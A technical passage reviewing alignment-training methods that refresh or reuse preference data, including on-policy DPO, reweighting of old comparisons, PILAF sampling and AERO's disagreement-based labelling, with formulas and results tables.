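| Lookahead FPO | Fresh pairs after every small policy update | Reward model close to its optimum | The previous reward model, and score gradients |

Fresh labels are the hardest requirement to meet. In the AHO robot experiment, labeling new pairs for every reward update would have required up to 25,600 comparisons per round, but the program collected about 20. If people label one batch a week, as they did for Anthropic and Meta, 100 reward updates with fresh labels would take almost two years. Practical bilevel programs therefore reuse old pairs, which distorts the data-dependence term, or get labels from another reward model, as SAIL's DPR variant does.

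The extra compute varies widely. SAIL's variants took 12% to 189% longer to train than DPO. Gauthier and colleagues count one additional gradient evaluation per response for FPO's relaxed correction.

### Collecting new comparisons in rounds

The most direct alternative is to repeat DPO on new response pairs sampled from the latest policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can need far fewer labels than using one large batch from the starting policy. The explanation relies on coverage, which measures how well a policy's samples distinguish the responses that matter under the target policy. The target policy is the one that maximises the true reward minus a KL penalty.

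With two responses, the coverage coefficient is the number of mixed pairs the target policy would produce divided by the number the current policy produces. In the earlier example with responses A and B, it is $495/180=2.75$ for the reference policy. The coefficient is 1 when the current policy matches the target. A higher value means the developer needs more labels for the same accuracy.

Let $r_k$ be a bound on the distance between the policy's parameters and the target's after round $k$, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage coefficient within distance $r$. For batches of $n$ comparisons, the analysis gives

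$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{c\,C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $c$ collects the other factors. A first batch brings the policy closer to the target, which lowers $C$ and makes the next batch more informative.

For example, with the general bound $C(r)=e^{2r}$, a starting distance of 3 and $c/n=0.005$, three rounds reduce the distance bound to 1.42, then 0.29, then 0.09. If the developer instead collects all three batches from the starting policy, the bound is 0.82, and reaching 0.09 would take about 225 batches.

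Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any method that uses only comparisons from the starting policy. In the worst case, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $R$ is the starting distance. On-policy DPO needs about

$$\max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C(R)\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big),$$

so it doesn't multiply the large coverage coefficient by $1/\varepsilon^2$. Both methods still need a first batch of order $C(R)$, because at the start they sample from the same policy.

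These formulas describe how the label count grows, but they can't be used to plan a labeling budget because the theorem's constant is at least 2,800, before factors for the number of features. The theorem also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the log-linear policy class contains the target policy. Under those conditions, ordinary refitting already converges to the right policy, whereas the bilevel prediction loss is usually biased. The theory therefore supports collecting fresh data in a setting where the data-dependence term isn't needed.

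Under a further condition on how fast coverage worsens with distance, the best schedule uses large batches at the beginning and end and smaller ones in between. The early batches need to be large to make up for poor coverage, and the last one needs to be large because it determines the final precision.

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using labels from a reward model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length.

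| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three epochs | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% |

On-policy DPO finished 4 points ahead, but it received new labels in every round. It also received new labels throughout the summarisation experiment, while offline DPO trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first on-policy round. Offline DPO's performance levelled off early and then declined, while on-policy DPO kept improving. But the on-policy run had about five times as many labelled pairs by the end, so the result doesn't show how much fresh sampling helps when the number of labels is fixed.

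*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds that iterative DPO consistently beats offline DPO, and describes the repeated generation and annotation as computationally intensive.

Like other forms of iterative RLHF, on-policy DPO leaves the effect of each update on the next batch out of its gradient.

### Reweighting old comparisons

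Ackermann and colleagues avoid new labels altogether. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, refits the reward model to the original comparisons but gives each pair the weight

$$w(y,y')=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

The weighted loss has the same expected value as the ordinary loss on pairs from the new policy. In the two-response example, where the probability of A rises from 10% to 45%, a mixed pair gets a weight of 2.75 and a pair of A's gets 20.25.

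Reweighting reproduces repeated refitting, not the bilevel solution. In the length example with $\beta=1$ and unlimited comparisons from the uniform reference policy, reweighting and retraining until nothing changes gives $w\approx0.29$. Collecting fresh comparisons in every round gives the same value, while the bilevel value is 0.22. The difference arises because the weights are held constant during each refit, even though they change between refits.

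Exact weights are impractical for long responses. If the new policy makes every token 10% more likely, a pair of 50-token responses has a weight of almost 14,000. A few such pairs can dominate the fit, and Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. They therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001 in all their main language-model experiments. This turns 14,000 into 1.01, which removes most of the correction.

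The new method outperformed PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used in RLHF, on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. A large reward model compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries. PPO won 62.9% of these comparisons, while the new method won 71.4% with two reward models trained in sequence and 73.6% with three, averaged over three seeds. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, PPO won 57.0% and the new method won 70.4% with three reward models.

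Most of the two-stage method's gain probably came from updating the reference policy for the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues move this reference to the latest policy when they refit the reward model. In a single-seed ablation, the win rate was 59.6% for PPO, 67.5% for PPO with only the reference moved, and 68.6% for the full two-stage method, so the corrected reward model added about 1 point of the 9-point gain.

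Moving the reference weakens the penalty. In the two-response example, the first stage raises A from 10% to 45%. A second stage with the same reward and the new reference raises it to 86%, as halving $\beta$ would have done. Kim and colleagues warn that in a different algorithm, this compounding makes the policy collapse onto its highest-scoring response after many rounds. Ackermann and colleagues tested PPO with weaker penalties. Tuning $\beta$ improved PPO's score under the large reward model, but not to the level of the full method.

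They also found that refitting less often worked better. Policies trained on 100,000 samples between refits scored higher than those trained on 25,000 or 50,000. Each refit resets the network that PPO uses to estimate future reward, and they suspect that frequent resets leave it inaccurate for too much of the training. A bilevel method that changes the reward model in small steps wouldn't necessarily need such resets, but this result shows that updating the reward model more often can lower scores.

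Reweighting old data can't recover information about responses the old policy never sampled. The developer also has to know the probability that the old policy gave each response, which is often impossible for public datasets with responses from many models.

### Choosing which pairs to label

PILAF, the sampling method of Feng and colleagues, corrects the direction of the DPO update by changing which pairs people label. Let $g$ be the predicted reward gap for a pair and $g^*$ the true gap. The pair's contribution to the DPO update is proportional to

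$$\sigma(g^*)-\sigma(g)\approx\sigma'(g)\,(g^*-g).$$

The gradient of the true objective depends on $g^*-g$ without the factor $\sigma'(g)$. This factor is 0.25 at a gap of zero and 0.105 at a gap of 2, so DPO gives too little weight to pairs with large predicted gaps. PILAF compensates by sampling these pairs more often.

It does this with two altered versions of the policy:

$$\pi^{+}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)},\qquad\pi^{-}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-r_\theta(x,y)},$$

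where $r_\theta=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the policy's implied reward. Some pairs consist of two ordinary samples, and the others have one response from $\pi^+$ and one from $\pi^-$. In the right proportions, this multiplies the frequency of each pair by

$$1+\tfrac12\big(e^{g}+e^{-g}\big)=\frac{1}{2\sigma'(g)},$$

which cancels the unwanted factor. Compared with ordinary sampling, a pair with a predicted gap of 2 becomes 2.4 times as common relative to a pair with no gap.

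In the two-response example with $\beta=1$, the policy gives A 45% of the time. The altered versions give A 86% and 10% of the time, so 79% of their pairs contain both responses, compared with 49.5% of ordinary pairs.

The exact proportions are too expensive to compute for a language model, so the practical version of PILAF uses each kind of pair half the time. It also applies the change token by token. If $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the two models' logits (their scores for each possible next token, before conversion to probabilities), the altered policies use

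$$(1+\beta)h_\theta-\beta h_{\text{ref}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-\beta)h_\theta+\beta h_{\text{ref}}.$$

Sampling from either version requires running both models, so a pair takes three model passes on average instead of two. The number of labels per pair is the same.

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with $\beta=0.1$ and used a separate reward model to label pairs and score the results. In the table, the objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Iterative DPO collected a large batch before training, and online DPO collected new pairs at every step.

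| Sampling | Iterative: objective | Iterative: KL | Online: objective | Online: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary samples | −13.68 | 35.2 | −7.11 | 21.5 |
| Best and worst of 8, by implied reward | −13.37 | 32.4 | −6.77 | 12.4 |
| One sample from the policy, one from the reference | −12.80 | 22.9 | −8.96 | 16.5 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | 25.0 | −6.42 | 15.4 |

PILAF had the best objective value in both the iterative and online settings. About three quarters of its gain over ordinary sampling in the iterative setting, and nearly nine tenths in the online setting, came from lower KL divergence rather than higher reward.

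In the iterative setting, PILAF matched the baselines' final rewards with about 40% less training, which would also save about 40% of the labels. It would save only about 10% of the model passes used for generation, because it needs 60% as many pairs but each pair takes 1.5 times as many passes.

PILAF looks only one update ahead, so it doesn't account for how that update will change later pairs. Its guarantee also doesn't cover preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent.

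Other methods change the training objective to encourage exploration. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) describes one of these, self-exploring language models (SELM), which adds an optimistic term to the DPO loss. The term favours responses that might earn a high reward but are unlike those seen so far.

Exploration doesn't always help. The method in the third row of the table, which combines an exploratory sampling rule with an optimistic loss, beat ordinary sampling in the iterative setting but did worse in the online one. Singhal and colleagues tested COPO, which adds a bonus for rarely seen responses, though they had to adapt it to their setting. Its final AlpacaEval 2 win rate was higher than online DPO's on one model and lower on two.

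Kim and colleagues propose a more systematic approach that takes half of the pairs from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution computed before training. In theory, two rounds are enough, no matter how poor the starting policy's coverage is. But the developer has to optimise the fixed distribution over the possible responses to every prompt, which is feasible only for small problems.

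### Spending labels where reward models disagree

AERO saves labels by asking for them only on some prompts. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and 20 small reward models, which share one encoding of the text, each vote for the best. If $p_j$ is the share of votes for response $j$, the disagreement is the entropy

$$-\sum_j p_j\log p_j.$$

This measure of disagreement is zero for a unanimous vote and 0.69 for an even split between two responses. In each batch, AERO sets the threshold that best separates high-disagreement prompts from low-disagreement ones.

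Prompts on which the 20 reward models disagree strongly go to the labeller. One randomly chosen reward model picks the first response, and the second is the one whose reward gap from the first varies most across the models. For the remaining prompts, the reward models label the pair on which their average prediction is most confident. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the reward models train only on the labeller's, so they aren't trained on their own errors.

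AERO also leaves out pairs that the reward models score as near-ties, roughly those with predicted probabilities between 29% and 71%. Unlike PARL's penalty on near-ties, this filter gives the reward model no incentive to misestimate the gap in the remaining pairs.

The table gives final length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the number of labels in brackets. SEA is an earlier method that also uses several reward models and synthetic labels, but doesn't choose prompts by disagreement.

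| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama-3 8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used about half as many labels as online DPO and had a higher win rate on every model. Its advantage over SEA is mainly that it used fewer labels, since their win rates on Llama are almost equal. The 8B results come from one seed. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, there was no clear difference between AERO, online DPO and the untrained 8B model after adjusting for style.

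Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with a control that sent the same share of prompts to the labeller at random, and AERO did better in all three paired runs. This supports AERO's way of choosing prompts. Its automatic threshold seems less important, because sending a fixed share of the highest-disagreement prompts worked almost as well.

Over three runs with the 1B model, AERO needed 110,200 fewer labels than online DPO, but it generated ten times as many responses and used about 160 GPU-hours instead of 67. Christiano and colleagues reported that comparing short video clips took people three to five seconds. At that rate, the saved labels would take 92 to 153 hours of human work, and comparing written answers takes longer. AERO also did better than online DPO at equal compute once each run had used about 12 GPU-hours.

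Reward models can agree and still be wrong. When Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 synthetic labels, 76.4% matched the labeller's choice. The reward models can also make the same mistakes, because they use the same encoding. In the length example, 20 models that score only length would soon agree on the wrong ranking, and AERO would then stop collecting labels for the prompts where they are most needed. The labeller in these experiments was a reward model that always gave the same answer to the same comparison, so the experiments don't test how AERO handles inconsistent human choices.

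### Comparing the methods at equal cost

The experiments closest to a direct comparison cover only part of the question. Agrawal's GPT-2 study compared repeated rounds of DPO and SAIL but reported no numerical results. Gauthier and colleagues gave standard RLHF and lookahead FPO the same number of reward-model labels, but FPO makes the policy the leader, so their comparison doesn't test the data-dependence term.

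A fair test would also give the simpler method as much compute as the bilevel method. A developer could use the extra time that SAIL's DPR variant takes to run more rounds of on-policy DPO. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the second and third rounds added 3.3 and 2.3 points. Neither paper shows which use of the time is better.

### How developers refresh preference data

The simpler methods appear in published descriptions of language-model training. According to Ackermann and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3 in several stages of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In rejection sampling, the developer generates several responses and keeps those that score best. None of these steps needs a hypergradient, though a developer could use one without disclosing it.

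Ackermann and colleagues describe *RLHF Workflow*, an iterative DPO method in which an existing reward model, rather than people, labels each new batch of responses. The policy's data change each round, but the reward model stays fixed, so a bilevel method has no refit to improve. Singhal and colleagues mention commercial systems that collect comparisons by asking users to choose between two responses, but their experiments don't cover this setting.

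Song (2026) notes in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that fresh responses match the policy better than fixed ones, but can make training unstable when their quality is low.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that recent systems increasingly mix offline data, preference training, online reinforcement learning and feedback from verifiers, which are programs that check an answer directly. When a fixed program can check the answer, as with a mathematical result or code that has tests, the developer has no reward model to refit, so the dependence that bilevel formulations describe doesn't arise.
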